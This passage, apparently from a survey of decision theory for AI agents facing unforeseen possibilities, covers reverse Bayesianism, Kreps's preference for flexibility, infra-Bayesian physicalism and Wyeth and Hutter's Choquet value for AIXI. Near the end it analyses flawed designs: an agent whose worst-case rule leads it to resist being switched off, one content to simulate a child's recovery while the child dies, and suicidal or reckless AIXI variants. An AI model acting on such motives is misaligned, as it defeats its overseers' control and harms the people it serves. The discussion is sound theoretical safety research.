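| The coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 | Heads to tails |

The unrestricted rule fails in both cases. At first, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have a credence of 0.5. If they must stay equal, the credence that the other tenant is singing must be zero. Dropping some of the ratios doesn't help if the rule uses only the old credences and the logical relations between the propositions, because it must then drop the same ratios in both cases, which gives the wrong answer in one of them.

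Mahtani concludes that the agent had attitudes to the new possibility before it came to mind. A first-time guest in what looks like shared housing would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. This conclusion seems right for people, but a program that stores only its credences has no such attitudes. Its designer could have it also store the reasons for them. The 0.5 for heads came from the coin's symmetry, which a new engraving doesn't affect, and the 0.5 for the landlord came from there being two candidates.

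Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani by separating the change in the agent's list of possibilities from the change in its credences, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows for ordinary evidence that arrives along with the new possibility, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old states. It can also matter who raises the possibility. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a party to a contract may mention a contingency for strategic reasons. The listener has to consider why, so the model keeps the old ratios only among the kinds of speaker that the listener can't rule out.

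### What the new outcome is worth

A rule for credences isn't enough to make a decision. Suppose a walk is worth 10 on a dry day and 2 in the rain, and staying at home is worth 4. Before the agent hears of snow, the walk has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so it should go. Afterwards the expected utility is

$$0.32\times10+0.48\times2+0.2\,u=4.16+0.2\,u,$$

where $u$ is the value of walking in snow. The agent should go if $u$ is above −0.8.

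The old preferences don't determine $u$. In Karni and Vierø's theorem, the new utility function matches the old one on the old outcomes, and its value for the new outcome comes from how the agent ranks lotteries that include it. De Blanc's method would produce a number based on which old states the new one resembles. Refinement is a little more constrained. If the donor still values late nets at 4 after noticing that half of them are treated with insecticide, the averaging rule requires the values of treated and untreated nets to average 4, but they could be 7 and 1 or 5 and 3.

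Discovering new possibilities may also change how an agent values the old ones. Karni and Vierø cite one experiment that failed to reject invariant risk preferences and another in which exposure to unknown possibilities changed people's attitudes to risk, though the subjects may have suspected further surprises. When the discovery is moral, it is doubtful that the old preferences should stay the same. A budget agent that considers for the first time whether patients consent to treatment may have good reason to change its ranking of the old outcomes.

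The problem also arises for agents that learn values by trial and error. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) proves that the average gap between an agent's value estimates and the true optimal values jumps when the agent meets a state it didn't know existed.

### Preparing for a change of taste

An agent can also expect its own values to change and prepare for this by keeping its options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences among menus, from each of which the agent will later choose one item. Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains, and that if adding an item to a menu is worthless, it remains worthless once other items join the menu. An agent with such preferences acts as if it valued each menu $M$ by

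$$V(M)=\sum_s\mu(s)\max_{x\in M}U(x,s).$$

Here $s$ is a possible future taste, $\mu(s)$ is its probability, and $U(x,s)$ is the value of item $x$ to an agent with that taste.

Suppose an agent is choosing a restaurant for a dinner some months away. It thinks there is a 60% chance that it will want fish and a 40% chance that it will want steak. The dish it wants will be worth 10 and the other 0. A restaurant that serves only fish is therefore worth 6, one that serves only steak is worth 4, and one that serves both is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The agent should be willing to give up as much as 4 units of utility to have both dishes available rather than only fish. If it were certain what it would want, the restaurant serving both would be worth no more than the better of the other two. A budget agent that expected to revise its moral view would also have a reason to avoid a contract that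 ruled out one of the programmes.

The agent's choices don't reveal $\mu$ and $U$ separately. Another agent might think the two tastes equally likely, and value fish at 12 when it wants fish and steak at 8 when it wants steak. The three menus are again worth 6, 4 and 10, so we can't tell whether the agent is likely to want fish or will want it strongly, just as we couldn't separate the budget agent's credence in a moral view from the scale of that view.

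Even the list of tastes is uncertain in Kreps's theorem. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of an agent that simply prefers longer menus. With three dishes, at least two quite different lists of equally likely tastes would explain this:

| Taste | First list: fish, steak, curry | Second list: fish, steak, curry |
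|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

The numbers are illustrative. Dekel and colleagues tell such lists apart by putting lotteries on the menu. If a menu has fish and a coin toss between steak and curry, adding a toss between fish and steak has no value under the first list, because some other item is always at least as good. Under the second, an agent with taste 1 would value the new toss at 2.5 and each other item at 2, so the longer menu is better.

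They prove that menus of lotteries identify the list of tastes, provided that each future taste follows expected utility theory. The main condition, which is mild, is that the agent doesn't care about getting an extra option to randomise among the items on its menu. They also allow the agent to prefer a shorter menu, as when it expects to be tempted. But the proof doesn't separate a taste's likelihood from its intensity, so 0.6 × 10 still can't be distinguished from 0.5 × 12.

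Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, responds by letting the choice of menu depend on outside information. Suppose the fish menu is worth 8 and the steak menu 2 when the forecast is hot, and they are worth 3 and 7 when it is cold. If the forecast affects how likely each taste is but not how strong, and we know how likely each forecast is, these values imply that the agent has an 80% chance of wanting fish in hot weather and 30% in cold, and values whichever dish it wants at 10. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) states exactly when outside information lets us separate beliefs from tastes in this way.

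The choices may not reflect probabilities. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that an agent that is extremely pessimistic about its future tastes could make the same choices. Suppose fish is worth 6 and steak 10 under one possible taste, and fish is worth 10 and steak 4 under another. If the agent values each menu by its worst case, the three menus are again worth 6, 4 and 10.

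### Expecting a surprise without being able to describe it

Dekel and colleagues suggest that menus can represent an agent that knows its picture of the world is incomplete. Such an agent doesn't have to list the events it can't foresee, because it cares only about how its actions will turn out and can instead list the ways it might come to value those actions. They leave open whether an agent with a complete list of these ways has any unforeseen contingencies left. Relying on the list is a limitation for a designer, because if no taste on it favours salad, the agent will give up nothing to keep salad on the menu, however often its tastes have surprised it before.

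Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, instead add an outcome that means "none of the above" and give it its own utility, $u$. Suppose an established drug succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails. A new one succeeds 75% of the time, fails 15% of the time, and has a 10% chance of some effect nobody has yet described. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old drug is worth 0.7 and the new one $0.75+0.1u$, so a patient should take the new drug if $u$ is above −0.5. A more fearful patient, with $u$ below −0.5, might bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed and still take the old one. Karni and Vierø treat this pattern as a sign that someone is aware of their unawareness.

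Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make good sense of "something else". Defining it as whatever is left over seems to require a grasp of the whole range of possibilities, which the agent lacks. Karni and Vierø avoid part of the difficulty by considering only bets that someone could settle. Such a bet can promise a newly discovered outcome only in the event of a discovery.

The agent's credence in further surprises can go up or down after a discovery. Exploring the Earth left fewer regions to find, whereas the discovery of atoms raised new questions. Suppose the agent starts with 0.54 in rain, 0.36 in dry weather and 0.1 in something else, then discovers snow and gives it 0.2. If the agent keeps 0.1 on something else, rain falls to 0.42 and dry weather to 0.28. If the discovery makes the agent doubt its grasp of the weather and raise something else to 0.2, they fall to 0.36 and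 0.24. In Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), the agent treats a discovery as information about its own unawareness, which can also change the ratios between its credences in the old possibilities.

A single value for the unknown is too crude if an agent expects good surprises from some actions and bad ones from others. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) gives the example of someone who expects pleasant surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and unpleasant ones from its use in warfare. Vierø's model lets the attitude to the unknown differ between actions while keeping the structure of expected utility. An observer can check that something new happened, but not whether the agent had expected "something good", so the observer's description of the choice leaves out that expectation.

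*Unintended Consequences* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that is learning what causes what. An ordinary learner of this kind is always certain that the truth lies among the models it is considering, even if surprises have repeatedly forced it to abandon earlier ones. The modified agent values an action $a$ at

$$\xi(a)\,v^*+(1-\xi(a))\,E(a),$$

where $E(a)$ is the expected value under its current beliefs, $v^*$ is the value it assigns to unknown outcomes, and $\xi(a)$ is the weight it gives them. Suppose the tank controller expects 5 from its old heater and 6 from a new one, with weights of 0.01 and 0.2 on the unknown. It should switch if $v^*$ is above about 0.79. At a $v^*$ of −10, the old heater is worth 4.85 and the new one 2.8.

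The designer therefore has to choose $v^*$ and a weight for every action. A very low $v^*$ makes the controller avoid anything unfamiliar, including heaters that would keep the water warm more reliably, and a high one makes it experiment on the tank. After a surprise, the controller can describe the outcome and needs a value for it, which may be far from $v^*$. For example, researchers were testing sildenafil for a different condition when they found the side effect that became its main use, as Viagra.

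## Keeping the utility function and changing what it is defined over

The tank controller needed a new value after each surprise because its utility function covered only outcomes it could already describe. A designer could avoid this by defining utility over something that stays the same no matter what the agent discovers. AIXI's percepts meet that requirement, but an agent that values percepts may heat only the thermometer. In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed in 2021, utility instead depends on which computations the universe runs, whatever its physics turns out to be.

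### Judging a set of probabilities by its worst case

The theory builds on *infra-Bayesianism*, which is meant for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the world completely. Any agent that is part of the world is in this position, because it can't contain a full model of something larger than itself. Where an ordinary agent has one probability distribution, an infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of them, $C$. It judges each policy $\pi$ by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, and picks the policy for which this number is highest:

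$$\max_\pi\,\min_{p\in C}E_p[U\mid\pi].$$

Suppose the tank controller's old heater keeps the water warm with probability 0.6, and a new one does so with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If a warm night is worth 1 and the controller averages over the range, the new heater is worth 0.7 and the controller should switch. If the controller instead judges the new heater by its worst case, that heater is worth only 0.5 and the controller keeps the old one. Uncertainty is called *Knightian* when an agent assigns no probabilities to it.

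In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan an example of how averaging can go wrong. An agent sees a 0 or a 1 every day. The digits on even days follow a pattern it could learn, but it has no idea what produces the digits on odd days. If it assumes that the odd days are fair coin tosses and they aren't, it may never learn the pattern on the even days. If the agent instead uses a set of distributions that contains the true one, its expected utility is guaranteed to be at least as high as the worst case it calculated.

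Learning needs some care under this rule, because new information can lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose a street vendor thinks there is an even chance of a fair tomorrow, and has two theories about the town but no probabilities for them. If there is no fair, the vendor earns 10 under theory A and nothing under theory B, whichever product is stocked. At a fair, ice cream earns 0 under A and 6 under B, while tea earns 4 under both. Before knowing whether there will be a fair, the vendor expects ice cream to earn 5 under A and 3 under B, and tea to earn 7 under A and 2 under B, so the worst-case rule favours ice cream. But once the fair opens, ice cream might earn nothing and tea is sure to earn 4, so a vendor who considers only earnings at the fair would switch to tea.

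Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping track of what they would have earned in the situations they have ruled out. The vendor adds 5 to the total under theory A and nothing to the total under B, and sticks with ice cream. Nobody has built a physicalist agent, but *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first small learning agent that updates in this way. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learners, though only in problems where the situation is the same at every choice.

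### What it means for the universe to run a computation

Utility over physical states would bring back the ontological crisis, because each theory of physics has its own states. One could attach a translation into everyday objects to every theory, but Kosoy and Appel argue against this. The translation would become part of the agent's hypothesis, and a hypothesis that already defines paperclips can refer to them in few extra bits. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to add that a constant of nature doubles whenever all paperclips are red. An agent that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit would give this absurd theory about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one, which is far too much. The same exception written in terms of particles alone would need a long description of what a paperclip is.

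Kosoy and Appel therefore define utility over computations and their results. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the idea with the example of 7×9. It considers lists that give an answer to every computation the agent might care about. Most of these lists contain mistakes, and only some are consistent with everything that happens in the physical world. If every consistent list has 63 as the answer to 7×9, the universe runs that computation. If one consistent list has 16 and another has 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer. In that universe, nobody has worked out 7×9 in their head or on a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

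The agent starts with beliefs about physics, the results of computations, and how the two are connected. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* uses these beliefs to work out which computations the universe runs. For a program that can output only "yes" or "no", the agent compares what the physical world would be like if the output were "yes" with what it would be like if the output were "no". The universe runs the program if the two worlds would be completely different, but if they would be the same, the agent has no reason to think it does.

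In between, the answer is a matter of probability. Suppose a program checks whether 7×9 is 63, and someone has entered it into a calculator with a bad battery. The screen shows the program's output with probability 0.8 and stays blank with probability 0.2. Let $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$ be the probabilities of what appears on the screen under each supposition. The greatest probability that the universe does *not* run the program is

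$$1-\tfrac12\sum_x|P_{\text{yes}}(x)-P_{\text{no}}(x)|=1-\tfrac12(0.8+0.8+0)=0.2.$$

The method needs Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. If the agent were certain that 7×9 is 63, it would have no other answer to compare with 63 and would conclude that the universe runs the program regardless of what happened to the calculator. With ordinary probability distributions, the bridge transform implies that almost every program is always running.

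The agent also uses this comparison to connect a physical theory with its own observations, so the theory doesn't have to mention cameras or pixels. The agent knows its own program, which takes a history of observations and outputs an action. To find out whether a theory predicts that it will see a red room, it asks whether the world would be different under that theory if its program responded to a red room by raising the left hand instead of the right. If so, according to the theory, something in the world is running the agent's program on that input.

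### Valuing what nobody observes

The donor can now value a child's recovery from malaria by valuing the computation that the recovery carries out. The universe runs this computation in a distant village whether or not the donor hears of it. As under Jeffrey's theory, the bodyguard robot can value an outcome in which it is destroyed and its client survives. A new theory of physics may change the agent's beliefs about which computations the universe runs, but the utility function still applies.

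A utility function for physical things takes more work to define. To make an agent value diamonds, the designer chooses a theory of physics in which diamonds can be defined, and the agent values the computation that simulates a world with diamonds according to that theory. Kosoy and Appel worked out a similar construction for patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, but they did not know how to handle theories of physics that involve chance. The choice of theory can also matter, because a chemical definition of diamond and a quantum-mechanical one may apply to the same stones in our universe but to different ones in another. In Kosoy and Appel's view, neither definition would be the right one.

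Agents are also easier to compare when their utility functions share a domain. If one robot has a camera and another has a microphone, their utility functions over percepts take different inputs, so it isn't clear what it would mean for them to have the same values. Two physicalist agents have the same values if they have the same utility function over computations. Kosoy and Appel hope this will make it easier to give an AI its user's values. But a common domain does not provide a common scale, so it doesn't help the budget agent weigh one moral view against another.

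This approach has philosophical drawbacks. Kosoy explained to Filan that a physicalist agent treats a simulation of something as the thing itself, and that the number of identical copies of a computation the universe runs makes no difference to it. Kosoy's reason is that nobody can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires. Wei Dai asked whether a million copies of a person get a million votes. Under this approach they count once, at least while they remain identical.

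For the donor, this means that a detailed enough simulation of the child's recovery counts as the recovery. An agent with the donor's utility function might run the simulation instead of buying nets. The real child would then die, and the original theory can't count the computation of that death against the plan, though it seems that it should.

### More computation is never worse

Kosoy and Appel's theory obeys a *monotonicity principle*, which says that the outcome can't be worse if the universe runs more computations and their results are unchanged. This is an unintended consequence of the bridge transform, under which an agent can never be sure that the universe isn't running a given program. A description in terms of quantum fields might leave out finer structure, which could be running any program, including the minds of people in pain. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about this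 and judges by the worst case. If it would prefer a program not to run, the worst case is always that the program runs anyway, and nothing the agent does can improve on that.

The agent therefore acts on a different utility function from the one its designer wrote. If we consider only which computations the universe runs, and $S$ is that set, the agent acts on

$$\tilde U(S)=\min_{T\supseteq S}U(T),$$

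the lowest utility of any set that contains $S$. Suppose the donor's agent values the computation of the child's recovery at 10 and that of the child's death at −10:

| Computations the universe runs | Utility as written | Utility the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| Recovery only | 10 | 0 |
| Death only | −10 | −10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The agent is indifferent between buying nets that save the child and letting the child die while it simulates a recovery. It is also indifferent between a world with only the death and a world with neither the death nor the simulated recovery.

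In general, for such an agent, the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world, however terrible, never makes things worse. A selfish agent of this kind would regard its own death as the worst outcome, so it would have a reason to resist being switched off. Most people, however, can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would have been better had it never existed.

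Kosoy and Appel found this odd and weren't sure what to make of it. They thought it most plausible that people aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. The theory might also be wrong, or the strange conclusions might be right. They argued that an AI with this flaw would usually still do well by its user. It would go wrong if the only alternative to a terrible future was no future at all, but by then something else would already have gone badly wrong. It could also go wrong by creating several separate worlds, some good and some bad. They saw little incentive for that, except perhaps where an AI serves several people and gives each a world of their own. The donor's case suggests a more ordinary incentive, because a simulation might be cheaper than nets.

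### Removing the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces the bridge transform with a more conservative one. (Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics.) In the bad battery example, the original transform produces a set that includes the possibility that the universe runs the program with probability 0.8. The set also includes probabilities of 0.9 and 1, because something unseen might be running the program. The new transform starts from the members of this set in which the universe runs as little as the physical beliefs permit, here 0.8. It then adds only what is needed to keep the agent's beliefs consistent.

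Ogren proves that the agent can now believe that the universe isn't running a program. The utility function in the table then works as written. Buying the nets is worth 10 and simulating the recovery while the child dies is worth 0, provided the agent's physical beliefs rule out the child's death if it buys the nets.

Unlike the old transform, the new one can add possibilities when an agent makes its beliefs more precise, although one would expect greater precision only to remove them. Suppose there is only one way the physical world could be, and a computation has two possible answers. While the agent has no idea which is right, the new transform implies that the universe isn't running the computation, because the physical world is the same either way. If the agent narrows its beliefs to the first answer, the transform implies that the universe is running it, a possibility that the less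 precise beliefs had excluded. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar solution in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

The theory describes what a physicalist agent would want, but nobody has yet proved that such an agent could learn to get it. Neither version of physicalism has a regret bound like the one Kosoy proved for imperceptible rewards. Kosoy told Filan that a simple bound should be possible where the agent can do an easy experiment to find out which universe it is in. Ogren considers the lack of any connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the theory, and filling it will require a definition of regret that suits physicalist agents.

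### Histories that stop

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, keeps AIXI's original domain of actions and percepts and lets the designer choose almost any utility function over it. This leads to a problem that is easy to miss when utility is a sum of rewards. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing predictions after a while. AIXI can't leave these out, because no algorithm can identify them all. So a hypothesis may give some probability to a history without dividing all of it among the ways in which the history could continue. If $\nu(x)$ is the probability of a history that begins with $x$, the missing part is

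$$L(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_a\nu(xa),$$

where $a$ ranges over the possible next steps.

For example, a hypothesis might assign probability 0.7 to a history worth 10 and leave the other 0.3 unassigned among continuations worth between 2 and 8. The usual interpretation is that the agent has a 0.3 chance of dying, meaning that its history ends there. The designer then has to choose a utility for the shortened history. If it is 0, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to interpret the 0.3 as ignorance. Some continuation will happen, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which. A cautious agent assumes the worst continuation, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. An agent offered a guaranteed utility of 7.3 instead should accept under the first interpretation and refuse under the second.

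The cautious figure is an example of a *Choquet integral*, a way to average when probabilities don't add up to 1. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(U\ge b)\,db.$$

The integral adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that the hypothesis guarantees to outcomes worth at least $b$. In the example, every possible history is worth at least 2, so this probability is 1 for levels up to 2. It is 0.7 for levels from 2 to 10, so the integral is 2 × 1 + 8 × 0.7 = 7.6. This is also the lowest expected utility across all ways of distributing the missing probability, so the agent follows the same worst-case rule as an infra-Bayesian agent.

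Wyeth and Hutter prove that their theory includes ordinary AIXI as a special case. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation brings no further reward, so its total is the same as if the history had stopped. More generally, the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expected utility in which every shortened history is worth as much as its worst continuation. The example doesn't fit this pattern because it values death at 0, while the worst continuation is worth 2. Valuing death at 5 wouldn't fit either.

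This kind of caution can make an agent reckless. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a dangerous one with a reward of 2. Each time it takes the dangerous action, there is a probability of 1/2 that the hypothesis stops predicting anything from that step on, including the reward. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability is treated as death, with a reward of 0, always taking the dangerous action is worth 2/3, and the agent should play safe. If it is treated as ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because 1 is the smallest possible reward. The agent then prefers the dangerous policy, which is worth 4/3.

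The death interpretation has the opposite fault when rewards are negative. The agent's best outcome is then an early death, and earlier work on AIXI found that such agents would be suicidal. A cautious agent that is merely ignorant has no such motive, because it assumes that the missing future is as bad as possible.

Wyeth and Hutter also compare how hard the two kinds of value are to compute. Suppose a program can approximate a utility function from below, with estimates that only rise. They prove that if the function is also continuous and never negative, a program can approximate the Choquet value of the best policy in the same way. The agent can then eventually confirm that a plan is worth more than some amount, but may never be able to confirm that it is worth less, as with the total that rises towards Chaitin's constant. Under the death interpretation, even approximation from below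 may be impossible. The result doesn't directly improve the best known approximations to AIXI.

Continuity, which limits how much the distant future can matter, guarantees that a best policy exists, but it excludes Demski's button with no deadline.

Neither interpretation has a strong argument for it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no good reason to think that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An agent could instead ignore hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the rest, which in the first example would raise the 0.7 to 1 and the expected utility to 10. They suggest looking for a philosophical justification for such a rule.

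### Who supplies the function

Writing the budget agent's first moral view as a function of computations requires specifying which computations amount to a year of healthy human life. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values might be defined much as diamonds are, with a "theory of people" implicit in our brains in place of a theory of physics. Nobody has written that theory down. Even with it, two moral views could agree completely about which lives the universe would run under each programme and still disagree about which programme is better.

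The designer could give the agent a credence in each view, but Kosoy and Appel left uncertainty about the utility function to later work. Treating the moral question as Knightian doesn't avoid the problem of scale. With the original scores, the first programme is worth 100 under the first view and 50 under the second, while the second programme is worth 60 and 80. The second programme has the better worst case, 60 against 50. Multiplying the second view's scores by ten gives the first programme the better worst case, 100 against 60.

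Unlike a utility function defined over a description of atoms, a physicalist utility function can depend on the result of a computation as well as on whether the universe runs it. Suppose a program simulates a panel of doctors and patients who spend a year discussing the budget, and it outputs the moral view they accept. The designer can make the agent's utility depend on that output. With enough computing power, the agent could then work out the answer to its moral question as it would a distant digit of π. The choice of panel would still be an assumption that the agent can't question, as it was with a real panel. Running the program would also raise a moral question, since on this theory the simulated people are as real as the people on a real panel.

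Wyeth and Hutter's agent needs a utility for every possible sequence of actions and percepts, including, under the death interpretation, sequences that end early. The budget agent's percepts are reports about patients, so its designer would have to turn each moral view into a ranking of hospital records and decide in advance how much to trust the hospital.
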